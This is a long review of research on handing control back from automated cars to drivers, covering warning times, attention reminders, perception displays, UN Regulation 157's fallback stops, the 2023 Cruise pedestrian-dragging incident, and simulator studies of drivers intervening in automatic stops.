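In their 2026 review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint argue that outcomes improve as the time budget grows but worsen if it becomes too long. Their 2025 paper, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, explains that drivers need enough time to perceive the hazard, assess it and respond, but that if the request comes much too early, they see nothing wrong, may take it for a false alarm and may stop paying attention.

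There is fairly good evidence that more warning time helps at first. Gold's drivers manoeuvred more gently with 7 seconds' warning than with 5, and the Gothenburg drivers did better with 18 seconds than with 9. Damböck and colleagues (2012), cited by Pampel and colleagues, found that drivers approaching a closed lane changed lanes in better time with 8 seconds' warning than with 4.

There is much less evidence that outcomes then get worse. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues that gave drivers 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds for the manoeuvre after taking over. Drivers liked 4 seconds best, but all the takeovers succeeded. In a second study they cite, drivers preferred an interval of 7 seconds, and 9 seconds led them to pay more attention to their other task. Neither result shows that a longer interval caused more crashes.

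The Gothenburg experiment also found that drivers delay when they have more time. With 18 seconds' notice, they took 9.3 seconds on average to look at the road and keep looking, compared with 5.7 seconds when they had 9 seconds' notice. But the longer notice still had them watching the road much earlier relative to the obstacle, about 8.7 seconds before it rather than 3.3, if these averages are subtracted from the notice given.

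In the five-day Nottingham experiment, drivers kept closest to the middle of the lane on the fourth day, when bad weather forced an emergency handover with 10 seconds' notice and no earlier warning. This is weak evidence that long notice does harm, because the drivers had already had three days of practice and also heard an urgent alarm that day, which the researchers think made them concentrate. In the other Nottingham experiment, 50 seconds' notice did no measurable harm, although those drivers could not take over early and may have had no reason to think the request was false.

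A very early request could still cause trouble over months of use, if drivers learn that nothing happens for a long time after it. These experiments lasted from one session to five days, which is too short to detect this. The claim that too much warning makes takeovers less safe is therefore plausible but largely untested. A two-stage request, with a first signal to prepare and a second to take over, may avoid the problem because drivers don't have to act immediately on the first signal.

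### Matching the time budget to the driver

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should set a different time budget for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time left after the driver's first deliberate input. It consists of the safety buffer, which is the time the driver needs to complete the avoiding manoeuvre, and the comfort buffer, which is the time that remains after that. For example, if a driver with a 7-second budget acts at 2.5 seconds and finishes changing lanes at 5.5 seconds, the safety buffer is 3 seconds and the comfort buffer is 1.5 seconds.

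Researchers tested 57 people in a fixed-base simulator in Delft. The automated car approached an accident at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway, and participants had to change lanes to pass it. Each person did this nine times, across three traffic densities and three levels of a memory task. Denser traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply and come closer to a collision. They also felt less satisfied, more at risk and more pressed for time. The memory task had fewer effects and did not significantly change how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

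The researchers conclude that a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds is best for both safety and comfort, and that drivers want roughly the same buffer whatever the traffic or task. With a 5.5-second buffer, a driver expected to take over in 2 seconds would get a time budget of 7.5 seconds, while one holding a phone and expected to need 4 seconds would get 9.5 seconds.

The experiment gives only weak support for that buffer, because every request came 7 seconds before the collision site. Drivers therefore had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds only if they took over in 1 to 2 seconds. Drivers who respond that quickly may also be better at changing lanes, or may have met an easier situation. The results therefore cannot show that slower drivers would perform as well if they had more time, and the experiment did not test warning times longer than 7 seconds.

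Nobody in the experiment received an adaptive budget either. The researchers checked whether the proposed budget or the fixed 7 seconds came closer to the time drivers said they wanted. This comparison tests preference, and they say the method needs validating in more varied and real traffic.

An adaptive budget also depends on predicting how long each driver will take. Li's drivers in the earlier calculation took 3.6 seconds on average to take over. Adding a 5.5-second buffer gives a budget of 9.1 seconds, but about one response in 100 would take longer than 9.6 seconds. In those cases the car would reach the hazard before the driver touched the controls, unless it had predicted the slow response or could stop by itself.

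## What helps a driver notice and understand a fault sooner?

Much of the delay in a slow response comes from looking up, making sense of the traffic and deciding whether the car can handle the situation. Carmakers can try to help drivers complete some of these steps before they are needed. Attention reminders and driver-monitoring cameras are meant to keep the driver's eyes on the road, so that no time is lost looking up. A request to monitor the road is meant to give the driver time to understand the traffic before having to act. Displays of what the car detects are meant to make a fault visible, and training is meant to speed up the decision to intervene.

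### Reminders to watch the road

*Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) describes an early test of reminders to watch the road, conducted for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Fifty-six people supervised a partially automated car on a test track for three one-hour sessions, while an experimenter gave them tasks such as writing emails on a tablet. One group got a reminder after looking away for 2 seconds, another after 7 seconds, and the third got none. Each reminder began as a visual alert. If the driver did not respond, the car added an alert felt through the seat after 5 seconds and a sound after 10, at which point the driver had to take control.

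The experimenter also made the car drift out of its lane while the driver was busy with a task, sometimes with an alert and sometimes without. For the drifts with an alert, the averages were:

| Reminder after looking away for | Share of time watching the road and controls before the drift | Time to take control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 22% | 2.0 s |
| 7 s | 21% | 2.5 s |
| No reminders | 4% | 2.6 s |

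The reminders clearly changed where people looked, but response times did not differ significantly. With only 15 to 21 responses in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the 2-second reminders, compared with none, runs from 0.1 seconds slower to 1.2 seconds faster.

An alert at the moment of the fault made a much larger difference. When the car drifted without an alert, 23 of 49 drivers took control only when the experimenter told them to, and the others took control after an average of 4.4 seconds. With an alert, only one of 54 had to be told. The car issued no attention reminders during the silent drifts, so the experiment does not show whether a reminder would have helped. Blanco and colleagues suspect it could.

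Drivers also grew slower to respond to the reminders, taking 2.4 seconds on average in the first hour and 3.0 seconds in the second and third. About a quarter of the sampled reminders went beyond the visual stage because the driver had not reacted. After 97 of the 337 reminders that ended at the visual stage, the driver took control, although a glance at the road would have been enough. Some of these drivers may have been responding to a later reminder. The researchers had not explained why the reminders appeared, so drivers may have mistaken them for takeover requests.

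The later Gothenburg crashes show the same gap between looking and responding, because they happened despite reminders that kept drivers' eyes on the road.

### What wheel sensors and cameras detect

A car needs a way to tell when the driver has stopped paying attention. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) reports that, as of 2020, Audi, BMW, Mercedes, Tesla and Volvo mainly used hand contact with the steering wheel. A wheel sensor cannot distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is reading with one hand on the wheel. A camera that tracks the eyes can, but it cannot detect whether the driver has understood the scene or expects the car to deal with it. Such a camera would have classed nearly all the drivers who crashed at Gothenburg as attentive in the last 2 seconds before impact.

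Camera systems can also raise needless alarms. A system that reacts to every glance longer than a fixed limit gives the same alarm whether the driver looks at the radio on an empty, straight road or just before a sharp bend. Drivers who get many needless alarms may stop trusting the system.

Cabrall and colleagues tested a way to avoid this problem with 91 students in a desktop simulator in Delft. Four of the seven groups reversed the usual roles, so the student drove and the automation took over only when an eye-tracking camera classed the student as distracted after 3 seconds of looking away. For two of these groups, the automation took over only if the car was also within about 1 second of leaving the road or about 5 seconds of a collision. Two other groups supervised partial automation, one with a hand on the wheel and one without, and the last group drove with no automation. Everyone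 did a number-memory task on a laptop throughout, and two stationary obstacles appeared during the drive.

The students who supervised the automation were more distracted and failed to respond to the obstacles more often than those who drove themselves, with or without the backup. Using the driving context as well as the camera reduced unnecessary automatic control without making the drive less safe. Students disliked the version that relied on their eyes alone, but were as satisfied with the context-based version as others were with ordinary partial automation.

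Some of the students did not know they had a backup. The researchers hid its status because people cannot rely on a system they are unaware of. They found no appreciable harm from hiding it, but each drive lasted less than 3 minutes. Over weeks, an owner would probably notice the car steering by itself and might start to rely on it.

Among the Delft students supervising the automation, those with a hand on the wheel responded to the obstacles better than those without. At Gothenburg, holding the wheel made no significant difference. The Delft students spent the drive switching between the road and a laptop, so a hand on the wheel may have helped remind them of the driving task. The groups also had only about 13 people each.

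### Asking the driver to watch before control is needed

A conditionally automated car may detect something it cannot interpret, such as a person standing beside a motorway. It could issue a takeover request, but in most cases the person will stay put and the driver will have taken over unnecessarily. A monitoring request instead prompts the driver to watch the road while the car continues to steer and control its speed. The driver has time to look up and understand the scene, and only has to decide and act if the situation gets worse.

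Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested monitoring requests in BMW's moving-base simulator around 2013 (*Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*). Thirty-two BMW employees did a visual search task on a screen while the car drove at up to 120 km/h. The car issued six monitoring requests, each 6 seconds before it reached a possible hazard. Four of the situations resolved themselves. In the other two, a person stepped into the lane or a compressor rolled into it 2 seconds after the request, leaving the driver 4 seconds to respond. A reference group of 16 people drove the same route manually.

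Drivers who had been monitoring intervened an average of 2.11 seconds after the hazard began to move, and manual drivers after 1.70 seconds. The real gap is probably wider, because the researchers left out seven cases in which manual drivers had moved away from the hazard before it became critical.

Urgency alone could explain the small benefit that Gold and colleagues saw from the 2 seconds of monitoring. They had expected a response time of about 2.5 seconds, based on their earlier experiment with takeover requests. But that experiment would predict 2.5 seconds for a 6-second time budget, and here the drivers had only 4 seconds once the hazard moved. People in the earlier experiment who had a 5-second budget and no time to monitor responded in 2.10 seconds. Allowing 2 extra seconds for monitoring at 120 km/h also means detecting the possible hazard 67 metres further away.

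In 12 of the 53 cases analysed, the driver never intervened, whereas in all 25 manual cases the driver changed lane. The person stopped a metre into the lane, so the car narrowly missed them, but the drivers could not have known it would. Some participants had expected the automation to handle the situation, much like the drivers who crashed at Gothenburg. A takeover request makes clear that the driver has to act, but a monitoring request leaves the car in control and the driver waiting to see what it does.

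The researchers told half of the participants to put their hands on the wheel while monitoring. Drivers who had their hands on the wheel failed to intervene in two of 20 cases, compared with 10 of 33 for those who only watched, and they responded 0.3 seconds sooner. Neither difference was significant. The researchers grouped drivers by what they did rather than by their instructions, so the more cautious drivers may have ended up in the hands-on group.

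Participants rated the monitoring requests as comfortable and useful, though not very safe, and did not want a full takeover request every time. Four of the six monitoring requests in this study required no takeover. In daily use, most would probably not require one either, and drivers could learn to ignore them.

### Showing the driver what the car detects

A reminder or a monitoring request tells the driver to look, but not what is wrong. If the car shows which objects it has detected, a driver might notice that it has missed a pedestrian before it fails to brake. Wang, Yan and colleagues, in *From Awareness to Intent*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, tested such displays with 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator in Guangzhou. The drivers supervised partial automation in a city, and the researchers overlaid graphics on the view of the road. Each driver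 had one of four versions:

- coloured boxes and labels on the objects the car had detected
- a green line for the path the car planned to take over the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for its braking and steering margin
- both the boxes and the path
- no graphics

Half of the drivers in each group drove by day and half at night. Each driver encountered six silent failures, which triggered no alert. Three involved a hazard in plain view, and three involved a hidden one, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. In each failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran straight through it, or both. After each event, the drivers rated their situation awareness and their trust in the car.

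Drivers with the boxes rated their awareness 0.6 points higher than those without graphics, on a scale that went up to 7. The average rating was 5.2. But the type of display did not significantly affect whether drivers took over in time or how early they took over. They took over in time in 186 of the 218 failures analysed. The visibility of the hazard mattered far more, and drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when it was in plain view.

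Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. Their statistical model splits each display's effect into a part that runs through awareness and a remainder. For the boxes, these are 0.43 and 0.01, a positive net effect. For the planned path, they are 0.33 and −0.34, which nearly cancel out. The remainders were not significant. The awareness ratings also weaken the argument because drivers gave them after the event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well report having been more aware than someone who has just hit one.

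The study was also too small to settle whether the display had an effect. Each version was tested with 12 drivers, and the researchers calculated that they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. All the drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand, so they knew the car could miss things.

The planned path may have reassured drivers without helping them. Drivers who saw it, with or without the boxes, rated their trust in the car 16 to 21 points higher than those who had no graphics, on ratings that ran from 0 to 91, yet they did not take over significantly more often. A steady green line may make the car seem competent even when it has failed to detect something. Extra graphics can also make drivers feel less aware. Those with both the boxes and the path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those with the boxes alone.

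The paper's discussion describes a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers' awareness rises after dark, but this contradicts its own tables, where awareness ratings are lower at night. Drivers also took over 0.6 seconds later at night and succeeded less often, so any extra vigilance did not make up for the poorer view.

A simpler option is to display how confident the automation is, which helped the drivers in Hopkins's simulator. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off their boxes to avoid overloading drivers. A confidence display can warn the driver only if the software registers its own uncertainty. If the software misses a pedestrian, the display may show high confidence until the collision. The driver also has to look at the display, which takes attention away from the road unless the display is in the line of sight.

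### Adapting the request to the situation

If the car detects a problem, it could adapt the takeover request to the driver and the traffic. Placing the request where the driver is looking should help them notice it sooner, and issuing it earlier in heavy traffic should give them more time to understand the scene. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) propose such a system in *Your Interface, Your Control*, based on two simulator experiments in Saarbrücken.

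In the first study, 29 people did tasks on a tablet and received takeover requests 7 seconds before a hazard. The requests appeared either on the simulated windscreen or on a second tablet beside the steering wheel. People missed three requests on the windscreen and 15 on the second tablet. When they did respond, they took about the same time with either display, 2.6 seconds for the windscreen and 2.8 for the tablet. If each missed request counts as 7 seconds, the gap grows to 0.6 seconds and becomes statistically significant. The position of the request therefore mattered mainly because it affected whether people noticed it.

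In the second experiment, 37 people received requests to take over by sound and on screen, with a countdown of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. There was no hazard, and the automation switched off when the time ran out. Subtracting the average time left from each countdown gives takeover times of about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds. Drivers felt more rushed with 4 seconds than with 12, but the length of the countdown had no significant effect on their speed, steering or where they looked.

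Gomaa and colleagues recommend a time budget of 12 seconds in complex surroundings and 8 seconds in simple ones, but their tests found no sign that drivers in complex surroundings benefited more from a longer budget. They recommend the windscreen as the default display position because drivers respond faster to it, but contradict this by recommending the lower display for emergencies, when speed matters most. They also propose choosing the display according to the driver's gaze, but their results and discussion are inconsistent about which of two groups of drivers watched the road longer. Nobody has driven with the complete adaptive system, so these rules are still proposals.

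The wording of a request can also affect how quickly drivers take over. In another of the NHTSA experiments, 25 people used a tablet in a car that simulated conditional automation on a test track. When the request was to prepare for manual control and came with a countdown, they took an average of 17 seconds to take over. When the request was to switch off the automation immediately and the car began to brake, they took 2.3 seconds. Blanco and colleagues think the drivers given a countdown were following instructions rather than ignoring the message. A countdown that overestimates the time available could therefore encourage drivers to wait too long.

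### What training changes

Explaining a system's limits has changed drivers' habits more than their responses to faults. The Virginia drivers who were told that the steering was limited kept their hands on the wheel more, but the warning did not clearly improve their responses. The Gothenburg class and the Ingolstadt instruction sheet did not clearly improve responses either.

Practice has helped more, both for the Leeds drivers who experienced the same silent failure several times and for the Nottingham commuters. But these drivers improved within a session or a week, and the experiments did not test whether the improvement lasts through months of driving without a fault.

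Experiencing a failure can lower a driver's trust without making the driver watch the road more. In the NHTSA reminder experiment, average trust fell from 6.1 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale after a lane drift with no alert, but these drivers did not spend significantly more time watching the road immediately afterwards. Drivers who got an alert with the drift did spend significantly more time watching the road, though their average trust did not change significantly.

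## What does the vehicle do if nobody responds?

Some drivers do not respond to a takeover request at all, as happened with four participants in DEKRA's experiment. A driver may be asleep, ill or unaware of the need to take over. A car that lets its driver stop watching the road therefore needs a fallback, a way to reach a safe state without the driver's help.

### From the request to the standstill

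UN Regulation 157 sets out such a fallback in detail for automated lane keeping systems, a form of conditional automation for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The current series of the rules (UN, 2023) took effect on 4 January 2023 and raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing the car to a stop.

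The regulation is in force in more than 50 countries and other parties to the UN agreement, according to *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026). Some carmakers have still paused their conditionally automated systems, citing low demand, expensive hardware and the narrow range of conditions in which the systems work.

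Under the regulation, the fallback runs as follows:

1. The car detects a fault or a limit and issues a takeover request, using a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Built-in screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving.
2. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the lane.
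3. Within 4 seconds, the car escalates the request and adds a signal that the driver can feel.
4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, aiming not to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared.
5. At a standstill, the automation switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car cannot move off without manual input, and the driver cannot use the automation again until the next time the engine starts.

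The 10 seconds are a minimum, and the rule gives no general maximum. In the earlier calculation from Li's data, slightly less than 1% of responses took longer than 10 seconds. By the time those drivers reached the controls, the car might already be braking to a stop.

The driver's behavior can also start this sequence. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not found at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue the request.

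These intervals add up. Suppose a driver loses consciousness at 130 km/h, the car uses all the time it has for checking and warning before it issues the request, and the manoeuvre begins 10 seconds later. The car then stops about 64 seconds after the last signs that the driver was available. By then it has travelled more than 2 kilometres, though the automation has been steering and monitoring the road throughout.

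Later amendments do not seem to have changed the 4-second, 10-second or 4 m/s² limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises proposals up to June 2025 and mentions no change to these limits. A Council of the EU document lists Regulation 157 among the regulations that the UN forum might amend in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the roughly 90 amendments adopted that month as clarifications that keep existing rules applicable to automated vehicles.

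### Planned stops, emergency braking and stops after a failure

A minimal-risk manoeuvre depends on automation that still works well enough to detect traffic, steer and select a stopping place. Under Regulation 157, the car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which could be the hard shoulder, an emergency lane or the slowest lane of traffic. A car that cannot change lanes stops in its own lane.

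Stopping is not necessarily safe, since a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Karakaya points out that the term is "minimal" risk rather than "minimum" risk. Nobody can know the lowest possible risk in advance, because it depends on what other road users do.

The car may also have little time to reach the shoulder. Regulation 157 generally does not allow a lane change in the first 3 seconds of the manoeuvre, although there are exceptions, such as when the hard shoulder is about to end. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared from 60 km/h stops after 4.2 seconds, which leaves about 1 second for the lane change. From 130 km/h, it has about 6 seconds. At the lower speed, the car would have to brake more gently or qualify for an exception.

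An emergency manoeuvre responds to an imminent collision, which the regulation defines as one the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The car brakes as hard as necessary and may swerve, without first issuing a takeover request. It may leave its lane only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear well enough to assess the danger. Once the danger has passed, the automation keeps driving, whereas a minimal-risk manoeuvre ends with the automation switched off.

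If the automation has failed completely, it cannot carry out either manoeuvre. For these rare cases, Karakaya describes a simpler stop called a failure mitigation strategy, which is a function of the vehicle rather than of the automation. The vehicle may have to stop without information from the automation about surrounding traffic, so it may be unable to look for a safer place to stop.

Many failures leave the automation partly working, but for severe ones, Regulation 157 lets the car begin the minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds, and brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. Severe failures include a loss of electrical power, failed brakes, a sudden loss of tyre pressure, and rare faults in essential parts such as an electronic control unit. A single failed sensor does not count as severe unless something else also makes the car unsafe, so the driver should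 normally still get the full 10 seconds. Manufacturers must declare which failures trigger an immediate stop.

Carmakers do not always use these terms in the same way. According to Karakaya's summary, a 2019 white paper by Wood and colleagues, written for 11 companies including BMW and Intel, uses "emergency stop" for the response to a rare and severe system failure rather than to an imminent collision. It also counts driving on at a lower speed as a minimal-risk condition, while SAE International's definition requires a stop. In the white paper's example, a motorway system designed for 130 km/h can limit itself to 80 km/h. Braking at 4 metres per second squared would then stop the car in 62 metres instead of 163.

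### How far the car travels before it stops

If the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, its total distance in metres is

10v + v² / (2 × 4)

where v is the speed in metres per second. The first term is the distance covered before braking, and the second is the braking distance. The timeline looks like this:

| | From 60 km/h | From 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
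| Latest escalation | 4 s, 67 m | 4 s, 144 m |
| Braking begins | 10 s, 167 m | 10 s, 361 m |
| Standstill | 14.2 s, 201 m | 19.0 s, 524 m |

The car covers most of the distance before it begins to brake, and slowing down during the first 10 seconds would shorten the total. Gentler braking would lengthen it, so that at 2 metres per second squared, for example, a car travelling at 130 km/h would need about 28 seconds and 690 metres to stop.

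For a planned event such as a motorway exit, Regulation 157 requires the car to issue the request early enough that the car would stop before the event if the driver did nothing. On the timeline above, a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to issue the request at least 525 metres before the exit.

If a load has fallen off a lorry 200 metres ahead, the driver does not get that much notice. At 130 km/h, the car would reach it in 5.5 seconds, before the minimal-risk manoeuvre would normally begin. The automation has to brake for the load as part of its ordinary driving, without waiting for the driver. If it starts braking at once, the car can stop within 163 metres at a deceleration of 4 m/s², or within 130 metres at 5 m/s².

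The regulation requires the system to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it may operate. At up to 60 km/h, the car must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, it only has to use strategies that reduce the chance of hitting a pedestrian.

A 10-second wait suits conditions that the car can still handle for a while, such as worsening weather. It does not help when the automation fails to detect a nearby hazard, because the fallback never starts.

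### How the driver can override the car

The introduction to Regulation 157 says the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules add conditions. To take control by steering, the driver must turn the wheel with enough force for long enough. The threshold varies with how attentive the driver appears, which the car determines from whether the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task.

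Braking or accelerating switches the automation off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. If a driver with both hands off the wheel brakes harder than the automation does, the car slows down, but the automation keeps steering and issues a takeover request. The accelerator gives the driver less control, because pressing it must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements.

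The vehicle must also have a dedicated off switch with protection against accidental use, such as a long press or two buttons pressed together. This protection can delay a takeover, as it did for the Gothenburg drivers who released the buttons too soon.

Once a request or a minimal-risk manoeuvre is under way, the driver can also switch the automation off just by taking hold of the wheel, if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. A driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone would not meet this condition.

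The car may weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, such as steering towards a vehicle alongside. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching off automated driving until the danger has passed. Manufacturers may set different override rules for severe failures, but they must declare these rules and have them independently assessed.

When the driver does take over, the car must not switch automatically to a mode that continues to steer or control the speed. It may withdraw its steering support gradually, and emergency braking remains available. The restriction should prevent one kind of mode confusion.

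### What the rules require at each level of automation

Partial automation comes under UN Regulation 171. The UN text leaves responsibility with the driver, who therefore has to act as the fallback.

A partially automated car may still have a separate function that stops it when the driver seems incapacitated. Karakaya describes a classification from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute that covers such temporary interventions. Some can stop the car quickly without complete information about the traffic, relying on other road users to react. They could help an unconscious driver, but probably not the attentive drivers at Gothenburg who waited for the car to avoid an obstacle.

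Partial automation is also becoming more capable. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, describes rules that a UN working party endorsed in January 2026. The rules would let these cars overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways while the car checked that they were looking ahead. ETSC objects that a driver can look at the road without being ready to act. The Gothenburg crashes support that objection, though they do not show how often this would be a problem with the new systems.

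SAE International's levels allow a minimal-risk manoeuvre in conditional automation (Level 3) but do not require one. Regulation 157 does require one, and Karakaya reports that Japan does too. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the label "Level 3" alone whether a car will stop itself.

A Level 4 vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself, but it may ask any driver on board to take over first. SAE International also lets designers prevent the user from taking over if doing so reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle's fallback should not depend on a response from a remote operator.

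### The new UN rules are not all in force

In June 2026, the UN forum voted on a regulation and a parallel global technical regulation. The global text extends to vehicles that can operate without a fallback user, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. A fallback user is a person who has to be ready to take over.

As of October 2026, the new UN regulation (draft number 185) is still awaiting final adoption, despite the June vote. The UN notified the parties on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object (UN, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth do so, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote.

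The new rules take a different approach from Regulation 157. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative explained that they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on how the manufacturer manages safety, on its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough), and on monitoring vehicles in use. This lets regulators assess many kinds of driverless vehicle, but it gives the public fewer fixed numbers to check.

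GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 amendment to the draft global text that specifies a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", apparently the new term for a minimal-risk condition, and sets a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a separate SAE proposal under which automated features must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules when they leave their operating conditions, whether or not they rely on a fallback user. SAE proposed this for the guidance that accompanies the rules, and the final guidance may differ.

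The European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, are already in force. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

### When pulling over caused the harm

A collision in San Francisco showed that moving out of traffic can be more dangerous than staying still. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her as well. It stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath.

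Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. The investigators found that the taxi had dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph before its final stop. She was seriously injured.

Cruise explained the error in a November 2023 recall report to NHTSA, which covered 950 vehicles. The collision-detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic, when the vehicle should have remained stationary. Exponent found that one of the taxi's cameras captured the woman's feet and lower legs after the impact, but the software did not correctly classify or track her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without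 checking.

The taxi's brakes, steering and motor worked well enough for it to pull over, but its software misinterpreted the collision, and nobody was in the driving seat to override it. Regulation 157, which did not apply to the taxi, requires an automated car to respond to any collision that a competent and careful driver would recognise, for instance by stopping where traffic law demands it. To comply, a car has to identify what it has hit and locate that person or object before deciding whether to move again.

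## Does an automatic stop change how fast and how well drivers respond?

When a car can stop itself, a driver who does nothing may be safer than one who takes over. But in simulator experiments, many drivers intervened while the car was handling the situation, and some caused collisions. There is much less evidence on whether an automatic stop makes drivers respond sooner or later.

Much of what researchers know about this comes from four studies Karakaya ran in Munich and published between 2020 and 2023. His simulated cars completed every minimal-risk manoeuvre without error, so any collision during the manoeuvre happened because the driver intervened.

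### Drivers would rather go around the obstacle

In the first study, 49 people watched videos of an automated car approaching a stranded vehicle on a three-lane motorway. The car changed lanes to the left, moved right, or stopped in its lane. In the scenario that matched the later experiments, the car was in the right-hand lane beside a hard shoulder. For this scenario, 25 people thought moving left was safest, 18 chose moving right and stopping on the shoulder, and six chose stopping in the lane.

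However, when Karakaya asked where the car should end up, 29 of them chose the hard shoulder. They may have wanted the car to pass the obstacle and then pull over. But across the whole survey, 28 people said they would want to drive manually after the first manoeuvre, in which case the car might never reach the shoulder.

The preference for moving left was not strong. On a scale from 1 (not risky) to 5 (very risky), the average ratings for the three manoeuvres in this scenario were between 2.6 and 3.0. Respondents also watched a video and could not take control of the car, so the survey could only suggest what drivers might do.

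### Intervening in a stop that was going well

Karakaya then tested 56 people in a moving-base simulator. They did a visual search task on a tablet while the car drove at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane. When the car was 200 metres (9 seconds) from a stranded vehicle, it beeped twice and a voice announced the manoeuvre. About 3 seconds later, the car began to stop, either in its lane or on the hard shoulder. Each person experienced both manoeuvres during a 25-minute drive, and knew beforehand that the car did not need their help.

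Thirty-six of the 56 people (64%) intervened in at least one of the two stops. On average, they first used the controls 6.02 seconds after the announcement began. By then, the car was usually already carrying out the manoeuvre.

In 46 of the 48 interventions, the driver tried to overtake through the middle lane, where other cars were approaching from behind at 108 km/h. Four drivers collided with one of these cars, but nobody hit the stranded vehicle. Another five situations were dangerous. In four, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds or the gap fell below 54 metres. In the fifth, the driver crossed two lanes and came within about 20 centimetres of the guardrail.

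The approaching cars kept a constant speed, but real drivers might have braked in time to prevent some of the collisions. People may also be more willing to swerve in a simulator, where a crash cannot hurt them.

These drivers were mistaken to intervene, whereas those who crashed at Gothenburg were mistaken to wait for the car to act. Disagreement with the car's choice of manoeuvre accounted for 67% of the reasons they gave for intervening, and distrust of the automation for only 13%.

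German traffic law may have contributed to this disagreement, because it allows drivers to use the hard shoulder only after an accident or in an emergency. Drivers in other countries might therefore behave differently. Most participants were also young, with an average age of 26, so older drivers might behave differently too.

The most common reasons for not intervening were that the tablet task was too distracting (32%) and that there was too little time to decide (28%). People who left the car alone therefore did not necessarily agree with what it did, and some might have intervened if they had looked up sooner.

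### Blocking the pedals but not the steering wheel

The same experiment tested whether blocking the driver's input made the stop safer. Half of the participants could switch off the automation by braking, accelerating or pressing a button. For the other half, the pedals had no effect until the car had almost stopped.

The steering wheel stayed connected in both groups. For technical reasons, Karakaya could not disconnect it, and a wheel that did not turn with the car might have looked like a malfunction. Drivers in the blocked group could therefore still change the car's direction if they pushed hard enough against the wheel's resistance.

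| | Input allowed | Pedals blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervened at least once | 20 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Average time to first intervention | 6.29 s | 5.68 s |
| Collisions | 1 | 3 |
| Other dangerous situations | 3 | 2 |

Neither the intervention rates nor the times differed significantly between the groups. The groups were small, and the approximate 95% interval for blocking's effect on the intervention rate runs from a decrease of 39 percentage points to an increase of 11. Pressing a disconnected pedal also counted as an intervention, so the rate measures how many people tried to act, whether or not they changed the car's path.

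The blocked group had five collisions and dangerous situations in total, compared with four in the other group. It had three of the four collisions, but this could easily be chance. If four different drivers crashed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 61% of the time even if blocking had no effect.

The block disconnected the pedals but not the steering wheel, so drivers in the blocked group could still steer into the middle lane but could not speed up to match the traffic there or brake to avoid it. This may be more dangerous than having either full control or none. The experiment did not test disconnecting both the wheel and the pedals.

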